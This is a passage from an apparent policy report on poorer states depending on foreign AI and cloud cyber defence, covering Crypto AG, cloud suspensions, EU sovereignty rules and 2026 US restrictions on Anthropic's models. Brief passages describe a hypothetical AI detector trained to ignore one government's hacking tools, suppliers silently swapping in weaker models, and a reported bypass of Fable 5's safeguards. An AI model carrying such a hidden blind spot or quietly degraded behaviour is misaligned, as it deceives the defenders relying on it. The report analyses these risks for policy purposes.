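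Costa Rica kept its American money. On 4 February 2025 Rubio announced a waiver for the country, citing its work against drugs and crime. He praised its firmness against Chinese companies at the same press conference, but that does not show that the 5G decree secured the waiver. The money also came through a newer State Department fund that had more protection than USAID's programmes. Albania's case suggests that loyalty alone was not enough, since it had sheltered the exiles and broken with Iran and still lost the contract.

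The gaps remained in October 2025, when Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, urged Congress and the administration to restore the money and staff for foreign cyber assistance. Costa Rica meanwhile gained support from other governments. South Korea trained about 25 officials, and FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026) reports the first delivery of European equipment, with technical support from Spain's cryptology centre. A cut-off by Washington would do less harm now than in 2023, though American software still protects the ministries and part of the American grant was still unpaid at the time of the ministry's annual report.

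### From visiting teams to standing access

Molina says that when an institution is connected to permanent monitoring, his team gets an alert as an attack starts and can keep it from spreading. At other institutions, the team arrives after the damage to collect evidence. He says a well-prepared attacker can get in and take data within minutes, and automation lets criminal gangs do quickly what used to take them days. He has not confirmed any AI-assisted attack in Costa Rica but presumes that many attackers use AI.

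Against such an attacker, even a team that arrives in 36 hours can only clean up. If each of Costa Rica's 35 incidents in 2026 had needed a rescue like RECOPE's, the bill would have been 17.5 million dollars, more than the American programme's worldwide fund of 10 million. Most incidents are surely smaller than RECOPE's, but continuous monitoring would still be cheaper for a donor.

Continuous monitoring is also the task AI helps with most. If all 21 specialists spent their 40-hour weeks on monitoring alone, five would be on duty at any moment to cover every ministry and agency the centre serves. Software that automatically discards false alarms and isolates infected machines would let those five do far more. Without it, connecting all 84 of the country's municipalities would probably overwhelm them, and very few have joined so far.

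The same software lets the helper see more. A visiting team learns about one victim during one crisis, and the host can change the passwords after it leaves. A monitoring service that a foreign firm runs needs a constant stream of records, so the firm also sees the network on ordinary days. If the service can isolate machines, it can also disconnect a ministry, by mistake or on somebody's orders. Gupta describes a subtler danger in military AI, that a supplier or its home government could slow a service down or swap in a weaker model without admitting it. A state would notice a visiting team's absence at once but might take months to notice that a filter had got worse.

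Costa Rica's arrangement limits some of this because its own employees run the centre with foreign tools. The country must pay the salaries of 21 people every year after the donors leave. A state that cannot pay them would have to let the vendor do the monitoring.

### Crypto AG

One long-running abuse of imported protection involved cipher machines rather than AI. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold the machines to more than 120 countries over the years, and governments used them to keep their messages secret. In 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed from internal intelligence histories that the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The firm made secure machines for a few friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until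 2018.

The weakness was in the mathematics. A cipher scrambles a message with a long sequence that should look random to anyone without the key. American experts designed sequences that passed ordinary tests but had enough structure for them to work out the rest of the sequence. A customer could run the machine correctly for decades, on its own premises and with its own staff, and never see a fault. Local operation protects Malta or Costa Rica from a vendor's technicians, but it did not protect these customers.

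Crypto AG's customers paid for its rigged cipher machines, which probably did protect them from neighbours who didn't know how the machines were rigged. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. He did not know who really owned the company. Press reports then made the suspicion public, and several customers suspended their contracts. Iran soon went back to buying, perhaps because it thought its suspicions had been disproved or because it had no better supplier.

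A modern equivalent would be an AI detector trained to ignore one government's hacking tools. It would score well on every test the buyer could devise, since the buyer would have no samples of those tools. No such case is known.

### The African Union headquarters

China paid about 200 million dollars for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Chinese companies built and equipped it. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous sources, reported that technicians had discovered in January 2017 that the building's computer network had been copying data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. The network was reportedly busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. The African Union reportedly bought its own servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them.

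China's ambassador to the African Union called Le Monde's report absurd, and Huawei, which had supplied equipment, denied any part in a leak. The chair of the African Union Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also rejected the story, during a visit to Beijing. Le Monde published no network records that an outsider could check, so the allegation is unproved. But it is specific, and the African Union's denial is weak evidence against it because the building was a gift from China. In 2020 Reuters reported, citing an internal memo, that hackers suspected of working from China had stolen footage from the building's security cameras. China denied that as well. Even if the second report is true, it describes a break-in by hackers and does not show that the builders had left a way in.

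The African Union signed a new cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019, after a news report of spying. It may have judged the report false, or decided that any supplier would spy and that Huawei charged less. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the African Union believed the report.

### What never comes to light

Four rescues and two betrayals do not show how common either is. Helpers like to announce rescues because they want credit, and recipients because they want more aid. The public learns of a failure when services stop, as in Costa Rica in 2022, but seldom when a thief quietly copies files. Molina would not name the municipality where his team had found signs of automated attacks, and American officials would not name the two firms that helped RECOPE. Both had sensible reasons, but outsiders cannot check how well the protection worked.

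Secret abuse takes far longer to come to light. The Crypto AG operation lasted 48 years, and the public got proof only when someone leaked the agencies' histories of it. Suppose suppliers secretly abuse 20 of 200 arrangements, and each abuse has a one-in-ten chance of exposure within a decade. The public would know of about two cases and might put the rate at 1 per cent instead of 10. An arrangement with no exposed abuse after ten years would still have about a 9 per cent chance of being abused, so a clean record should reassure a buyer very little.

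These gaps make importing look safer than it is, but the benefits of protection are under-counted too, because nobody reports an attack that a monitoring service stopped before it did any harm.

A few of Costa Rica's municipalities are connected to the monitoring centre and most are not, so the ministry could compare how many days of service each group loses to attacks. Counting incidents would mislead, because monitoring finds attacks that the unconnected municipalities miss. The connected municipalities may also have better staff, and the ministry could allow for that by connecting the rest in random order.

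## Cloud services: who can read, change or stop a hosted system

A monitoring centre with its own staff, like Costa Rica's, may still depend on software that runs on a foreign company's computers. Many governments respond by requiring the company to keep their data inside the country, which helps against only some kinds of interference.

### Following one ministry's logs

A finance ministry might rent an AI service to detect break-ins to its computer network. Its computers would send their logs to an American cloud company's data centre in the same city. A model there would check the logs and warn the ministry about anything suspicious, and it could disconnect an infected machine.

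When a ministry's cloud servers are in its own country, its government has most power over the building. Its police can enter, its courts can order the company to preserve a server, and a foreign agency cannot simply carry one away. But local storage also puts the machines within range of anyone who attacks the country.

The chips probably come from Nvidia, and American export rules determine who may buy them. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) report in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that these rules delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Wherever the data are stored, a ban on new sales would hurt the ministry only when it needed to add or replace chips, because those already installed would keep working.

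Every instruction to the service passes through the control plane, the software that checks the ministry's account before passing the order to the machines. Administrators depend on it to add a server or give a colleague access. If the company suspends the account, the check fails and nobody at the ministry can open the logs, even though they may be stored nearby. Some functions also rely on computers in other countries. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, partly because customers elsewhere used functions that ran from there.

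Encrypted logs are unreadable without the key, but a company that holds the key can read them or hand over readable copies. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw them at any time. That works well for a stored archive, but a detection model has to read the logs to find a break-in, so they must be decrypted on the company's machine.

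Confidential computing makes it harder for a cloud operator to read a ministry's data during processing. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory. Before the ministry releases the decryption key, the processor uses a signature that traces back to the chipmaker to prove which program is running. The ministry then has to trust the chipmaker and the program's author, instead of the cloud operator, to protect the data. The operator can still switch the service off, whoever holds the keys.

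A detector needs frequent software updates, which can change what its model flags. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Many were on customers' own premises, which did not protect them. The crash was accidental, but a deliberate change would arrive the same way.

Support staff may log in from abroad to fix faults. In 2025 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. American "digital escorts" supervised them but often lacked the skill to follow what they were doing. After the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for that work. A small ministry is much less likely than the US Defense Department to find out who is servicing its systems.

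The cloud provider must also obey its home government, wherever the servers are. A single legal order can force it to read the logs, change the service or suspend the account.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for them, but in 2016 an appeal court ruled that the existing law did not apply to data stored abroad. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

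Prosecutors still need a legal basis. To read someone's messages they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if they have good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The act does not oblige a company to decrypt data it cannot read, which is the strongest argument for customers holding their own keys. Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each target.

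A company that receives an order under the CLOUD Act has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change it if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if obeying would risk breaking the law of a government that has signed an agreement with Washington under the act. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. For customers elsewhere, the company can still ask the court to weigh the conflict with foreign law, but the outcome is less predictable. Most weak states therefore have to rely on this second procedure and on the company's willingness to pay for a legal challenge.

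In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Foreign access to a ministry's data may be rare, but the ministry cannot rule it out.

The CLOUD Act covers only the reading of data. The power to stop a service comes from sanctions and export controls, which have received less attention in debates about data storage.

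### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to help state intelligence agencies. It requires those agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights, but it sets no test like probable cause and gives companies no procedure for challenging a request before an independent court. People can complain about officials who exceed their powers, though anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention.

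The law does not specify how far it applies abroad. Huawei has relied on a Chinese law firm's opinion that its foreign subsidiaries fall outside the law and that nothing in Chinese law requires it to install back doors. Critics reply that the wording matters little because the Communist Party has many other ways to put pressure on a company. Some Chinese firms have reportedly refused official requests, which suggests that this pressure has limits, but outsiders do not know what they are.

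Since September 2021, China has also required technology suppliers in the country to report newly discovered software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. This rule matters more directly for defence because Chinese officials may learn of a flaw in a foreign customer's system before the customer has a patch.

American law gives companies more opportunities to object, and companies have done so in open court. But under both legal systems, the supplier and its home government make the decision, and the importing state may never hear of it.

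### How much of the world's computing this reaches

Richardson and colleagues surveyed data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how far a government's legal claims extend through the companies that run them. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects described as serving AI, the figures were 27 and 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, accounting for 5 per cent of the investment, though these figures are probably too low because China publishes little. Projects operated by host countries' own companies accounted for 11 per cent of the investment.

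The researchers combined this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. American jurisdiction would then reach

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

or about three-quarters of the total. The formula uses money as a stand-in for capacity, and treats every project with no identified operator as if it were not American. If American companies ran three-quarters of the investment in those projects too, as they do where the operator is known, the result would be about 0.88. Missing Chinese data centres would push it down.

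A legal claim also does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government's claim succeeds depends on its power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states involved.

### Two disconnections in 2025

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The United States objects to the warrants because neither it nor Israel is a member of the court. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

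Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped serving the court. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. In both accounts Khan lost his mailbox, but neither makes clear whether the company or the court disconnected him. That question matters more for Microsoft's reputation than for the court's autonomy, because the sanctions would have forced the same choice even if all the court's emails had been stored in The Hague. Later that year the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

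In the second case the pressure came from Europe. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large refinery in western India. The European Union put the refinery under sanctions on 18 July 2025, and a few days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging service. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice on its own reading of European rules, that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff, and that Microsoft had locked Nayara out of its own data even though its licences were fully paid.

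Microsoft restored the services about a week after the suspension. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continued service with the EU. Stopping first and asking afterwards was the safer course for Microsoft, because it has subsidiaries and thousands of staff in Europe, where breaking sanctions can be a crime.

The Nayara case shows that a large supplier can be bound by several governments, including those of countries where neither the supplier nor the customer is based. It also shows that a customer with a capable court and a big home market can get a service restored. Losing email for eight days is a serious nuisance for a refinery, and losing intrusion monitoring for that long would be far worse.

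### Drones over the Gulf

Local storage can also make a service easier to destroy. In early March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third centre nearby in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

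Cloud companies protect customers from accidents by spreading each region over several separate zones. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of being down at a given time, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least two at once would be about 0.03 per cent. The failures in the Emirates were not independent, because one enemy was aiming at all three zones, and its strikes knocked out two of them. Customers could switch to a copy in another country if they had one, but those that had obeyed a strict rule to keep every copy at home did not.

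Iranian media presented the Bahrain strike as a response to the support such data centres give to the American military. If that was the motive, the operator's nationality helped make the building a target. In 2022, by contrast, Ukraine protected government data from Russian missiles by sending it abroad.

### What "sovereign" products change

Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three groups. In the first, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds software that keeps data in one place and restricts access. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. These promises are useful, but they would be unnecessary if the products had removed the risk of suspension and disclosure.

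In the second group, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. S3NS, controlled by the French defence firm Thales, uses Google's, and Bleu, owned by the French companies Capgemini and Orange, uses Microsoft's. An American request for data would go to a French operator, which can refuse it. The operator still needs updates from Google or Microsoft, so if a ban stopped them, the cloud would keep working but become less secure each month. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is separate from its other systems and has staff who live in the EU, but it gives less protection against American law because Amazon owns it.

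The third group runs disconnected from the supplier's network, and sometimes from the internet. In Malaysia, the local firm DNeX operates such a system with Google's technology. It would have withstood the kind of suspension that hit Nayara. Disconnection has a serious disadvantage for defence, though, because staff must carry in updates by hand and the detector receives information about new attacks later than connected detectors do.

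Other sellers move different parts of the service into the customer's country. Nvidia has led or supported what it calls "AI factories" in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam, often with a national telecoms company as operator. Ecuador's Telconet uses one for tasks that include urban safety. This removes the foreign operator but ties the country to Nvidia's chips and software. OpenAI offers local access to models that customers cannot inspect or retrain. It has also shelved a British data centre project, so a supplier may withdraw even when no government orders it to.

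The survey describes what companies have announced and does not include tests of whether any product keeps working when its supplier withdraws. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published it and receives money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google. The central finding, that these products mostly shift dependence rather than end it, is hardly in the sponsors' interest, which makes it more believable. The advice to accept some dependence on American firms suits the sponsors better, but the shortage of other suppliers also supports it.

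In the worked example of the bargain, the imported service cost 5 a year and a cut-off added 60. If the sovereign version costs 25 per cent more, the extra 1.25 a year is worth paying only if it lowers the yearly risk of a cut-off by more than about two percentage points. Software controls that only stop the operator from reading data would not lower that risk, so a state should pay for them only out of concern for secrecy.

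### The four European levels

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would write such distinctions into law. Member states would have to assess which of four levels of protection each public service needs, and the *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the conditions. The Commission reports that three non-European companies hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

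| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider under foreign control | Allowed | Allowed, if it shows that its owners cannot read data or disrupt the service | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the country | Barred |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data must stay in the EU |
| Staff | Support may come from outside, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens | EU citizens |
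| Foreign software | No special audit | Audits of security-relevant code, blocks on remote tampering, a migration plan | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development or maintenance |

Hardware is outside all four levels, so even a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips.

Level 2 deals with the problem in Khan's case. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot make it apply another country's sanctions, unless those sanctions are also lawful in Europe. It is hard to see how an American subsidiary could prove this while its parent has to obey Washington. In its critique *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), the European think tank Open Future nevertheless expects level 2 to leave room for "sovereign" products that involve the big American companies. The outcome will depend largely on what auditors accept as proof.

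At level 3 the Commission could admit providers from approved countries. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), one condition is that the country cannot force cloud companies to degrade or disrupt their services. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, conceded that American firms would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains law.

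Even level 1 requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition names no country but seems aimed at China.

The act is still a proposal. Several European organisations support it, while those that consider it discriminatory are mostly non-European, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the act to increase Europe's control over essential technology and help its industry grow.

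### Objections on cost

Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, argues that a strict ban on foreign providers would mostly harm European users. The Commission had recently used an earlier sovereignty scale to choose four providers for a cloud contract worth up to 180 million euros over six years. Only one of the four appears in the top three tiers of an independent ranking of AI computing providers. A lab pushed down a tier would lose months of engineering time, and a business without access to frontier models would lose the most productive tools. Barczentewicz wrote before the Commission published its proposal, so he is partly arguing against a stricter law than the one it proposed. His institute takes money from companies with interests on both sides.

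He also accepts that a location rule may cost little for specialised tasks that smaller open-weight models can do, which probably include scam filtering.

*Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) shows that the technology industry also objects, giving the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. But Open Future estimates that about 70 per cent of public-sector activity falls under level 1, which stays open to American companies. Level 2 may stay open as well, so the strictest rules would close well under a third of public-sector activity to them. For the rest, buyers could give a European bid at most 15 extra points out of 120, so a European company that trailed by 20 on price and quality would still lose.

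The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the one for the Cloud and AI Development Act a negative second opinion (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). In another opinion, on a version submitted on 30 April, the Board let the department proceed but asked it to add the costs of migrating and adapting systems to the summary table. These costs lock buyers in, and a buyer that ignores them will underestimate the price of leaving a supplier.

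### What poorer states can copy

Levels 3 and 4 depend on European companies that can take over. In a country without a cloud industry, a ban on foreign control would leave the ministry with nothing to buy. Technologically weak states also lack Europe's bargaining power. The American companies built more expensive products for Europe to keep access to its market, and their promises to fight suspension orders cover Europe. Ghana or Vanuatu could ask for the same terms but could not expect Amazon to build them separate clouds.

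The less expensive conditions are easier for other states to adopt. A ministry of any size can ask for a list of the software components in its service, a record of each time foreign staff log in, and a plan for moving to another supplier. It can also hold its own keys for archived data. But it needs staff who can understand what the supplier provides, and engineers who can audit source code are scarce in the states that most need them.

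Copying the rule on reporting software flaws could be expensive because it would probably exclude Chinese suppliers, as Costa Rica's 5G decree excluded Huawei, the lowest bidder. The rule addresses a real danger, so a poor state might reasonably apply it to the system that protects its tax records but let a Chinese firm host its tourism website.

Local storage deserves the most caution. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks in 12 per cent of data centre projects, with above-average rates in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. An encrypted backup abroad, with the key kept at home, may protect a poor state better than a second data centre in its own capital. The foreign host could still refuse to return the backup, so the state would want another copy with a company under a different government.

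Buying a European "sovereign" cloud would not free an African or Asian state from foreign law, because the supplier would still be foreign. Barczentewicz cites *King v. OVH*, in which a French company faced a Canadian order for data it held in Europe. The Commission's criteria protect customers only from sanctions that European law does not recognise. A refinery in Nayara's position would have lost its service even on a cloud that met level 4 of those criteria, and the supplier would have had better legal grounds for cutting it off.

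## The 2026 restrictions on access to AI models for cyber defence

Khan and Nayara lost their services because of sanctions aimed specifically at them. In June 2026 the US government told an American company to withhold its two strongest AI models from all foreigners, including allies, and the company could obey only by switching the models off for everyone. This is the most direct observation so far of a supplier's home government interrupting imported AI defence. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and few technologically weak states had access to the more powerful model.

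### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Mozilla used on Firefox, was too dangerous to release to the public because it could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Instead, the company gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Giving vetted defenders stronger AI than the public gets, or giving it to them sooner, is called differential access. According to Chatham House, the named partners were mainly American technology companies and banks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also had the model.

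On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It explains that most of the new partners were chosen because a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way protects the most people for each place in the programme. But a tax office serving five million people could hardly qualify on that ground, however weak its defences, so a small state would benefit mainly through vendors whose software it already uses.

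Access abroad depended on the US government as well as on Anthropic. In April the White House opposed adding more organisations, perhaps because they would leave less computing power for the government's own work. Japan obtained access through its finance ministry. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, promised access in about two weeks, and it came in the third week. Katayama said that her government had paid nothing. She mentioned no other concession, though a minister would be unlikely to announce one. British banks still had no access six weeks after the issue first worried the Bank of England, and the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, blamed political delays in the United States, according to Traders Union's *UK banks remain blocked from Mythos AI access*.

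### Governments outside the programme

On 23 April, India's finance minister summoned the heads of the country's banks and told them to secure their systems. Paytm, a payments company, and the body that runs India's payment network asked Anthropic and the US government for early access. In *The Making of a Mythos*, a paper from a defence institute in New Delhi, Pradhan (2026) doubts that buying such access is wise, because it would be expensive and a small shift in geopolitics could end it. Sending the payment network's code to a foreign AI would also fit poorly with India's policy of keeping important data in the country. Pradhan suggests working through Indian companies such as TCS and Infosys, which already serve Glasswing members, but expects the foreign partners to keep the most valuable knowledge.

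The Indian policy analyst Pranesh Prakash argued on 29 April, in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026), that pleading for access concedes sovereignty and that "a whim of US foreign policy" could take that access away. The American order came six weeks later. Its stated motive was security rather than a quarrel with India, but a bank that depended on access would have lost it either way.

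Financial officials in South Korea, Canada and Germany were also interested in getting the model, and South Korea has since pursued a cyber model of its own. In Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, the Indonesian analyst Tuhu Nugraha argues that countries with lower priority for access lose time to prepare and have no say in what counts as too dangerous to release. Nugraha proposes a shared early-warning system for banking, energy, telecoms and public services. This could spread warnings cheaply, but someone with access to the model would still have to issue the first warning.

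Kenya belongs to a network of governments, including Britain, Japan and the EU, that share information about AI risks. Chatham House points out that the network was not built for political action. On 3 June, Chatham House described nearly everyone outside a short list of recipients as excluded, which would cover most African governments. These governments lost little under the 12 June order except Fable 5, a public model that had been on sale for three days.

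### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went to the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so it went only to selected Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers but kept its other models running.

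The letter cited national security without giving details. The government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic judged minor. The company said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Washington had an argument for acting quickly, though, because a dangerous capability in public hands can do harm before anyone finishes assessing it. A government can also reverse a mistaken suspension more easily than a successful attack on a bank.

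Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. Two weeks later, however, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason. If it was one of the reasons, foreign defenders lost a tool partly because of a quarrel that did not involve them.

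The US government made its demands of Anthropic rather than of foreign states, whereas in March 2025 it had made demands of Ukraine. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. A Japanese bank's access therefore depends partly on commitments that neither the bank nor Japan's government made.

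The settlement also led Anthropic to add a stricter filter to Fable 5. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company admits that the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It tells users when this happens and passes the request to a weaker model. That is much better than the hidden downgrade Gupta fears in military AI, but foreign customers still got a filter their own governments had not asked for.

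### Remote access as an export

American export controls normally list goods, software and technology that companies may not send abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department can also write privately to a company to tell it that particular exports need a licence. The department has often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China. The letter to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter.

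*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, gives two legal grounds for the controls. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

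The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as controlled technology, or the use of a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had held that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export, so long as no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the department lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

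The letter's scope was also new. The rule about military intelligence lists particular countries, but the letter applied to everyone who was not American, so a Japanese bank needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence agency. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows.

This reading of the law matters to importing states because, under the older one, export controls could keep chips or a model's parameters from a country but did not cover services it used over the internet. Mayer Brown warns that the new reading could cover any American company that sells AI-driven cloud products, especially tools that find software flaws. Companies may also restrict access more than the government requires. During the suspension, JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, according to heise online's *Anthropic's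 AI Mythos*, and Goldman Sachs had removed Claude there in April, before any order existed.

### When Mythos came back

On 26 June a second letter exempted more than 100 trusted partners, all American companies and institutions, and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which organisations were exempted. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

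Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 at the same time. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that only approved American organisations had the model after the controls ended. The first dated case of restored access outside the United States is ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The European Commission confirmed its access on 10 September.

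| User | What it lost on 12 June | Back | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public users of Fable 5 everywhere | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 days |
| Over 100 approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | 26 June | 14 days |
| Cisco and Dragos, both American | Mythos 5 at most; they kept the older Preview | No wait for the Preview | None for the Preview |
| Japan's government and some banks | Mythos | Still waiting on 24 June | At least 12 days |
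| ENISA | Mythos, if it had begun to use it | Confirmed 10 September | Up to 90 days |

ENISA's gap in access is hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, lists the agency among those the order cut off. But other accounts describe an agreement in principle that the two sides were still working out, so ENISA may have lost promised access more than access it already had. One point in the talks was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Europe's own caution may therefore explain some of the 72 days between the lifting of the controls and the Commission's announcement.

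Japan's case is also puzzling because it had received Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention, yet Katayama described the service as suspended on 24 June. Either Anthropic had already moved its Japanese users to Mythos 5, or it withdrew the older model from foreigners as a precaution.

By September, the version of Mythos that ENISA had obtained was no longer the newest. Anthropic had produced Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor, according to Techzine's source, Britain's AI Security Institute had received. On 9 November, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2. Organisations in cyber security or biomedical research can now apply for access without waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still chooses whom to admit.

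### Patches and alerts without the model

On 21 August Anthropic opened a different way for defenders to benefit from Claude Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argues that most of the danger comes from letting people prompt the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask the model for an attack.

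Customers give Claude Security, a scanning product, access to code they own. Mythos 5 reads the code and lists its flaws, each with a category, severity, confidence level and suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Other security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way, to run in the background on one defined task.

A ministry that could never have joined Glasswing might buy this service, since any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. It also requires less skill than working with the model directly. But unlike Shadowserver's alerts, it has to read the customer's code. The customer therefore reveals as much information as it would with a hosted model and has less control, since it cannot ask follow-up questions or probe what the scanner missed. A ministry that feared the scanner was rigged, as Crypto AG's machines were, could plant a few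 flaws in a copy of its code and check whether the scanner finds them.

A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gives vetted defenders Anthropic's mid-range models with fewer blocks, and the company has said it will later offer them Mythos-class access. A $35 million fund of credits also pays for repairs to open-source software, which benefits any country that uses that software.

### Terms from OpenAI and from Chinese developers

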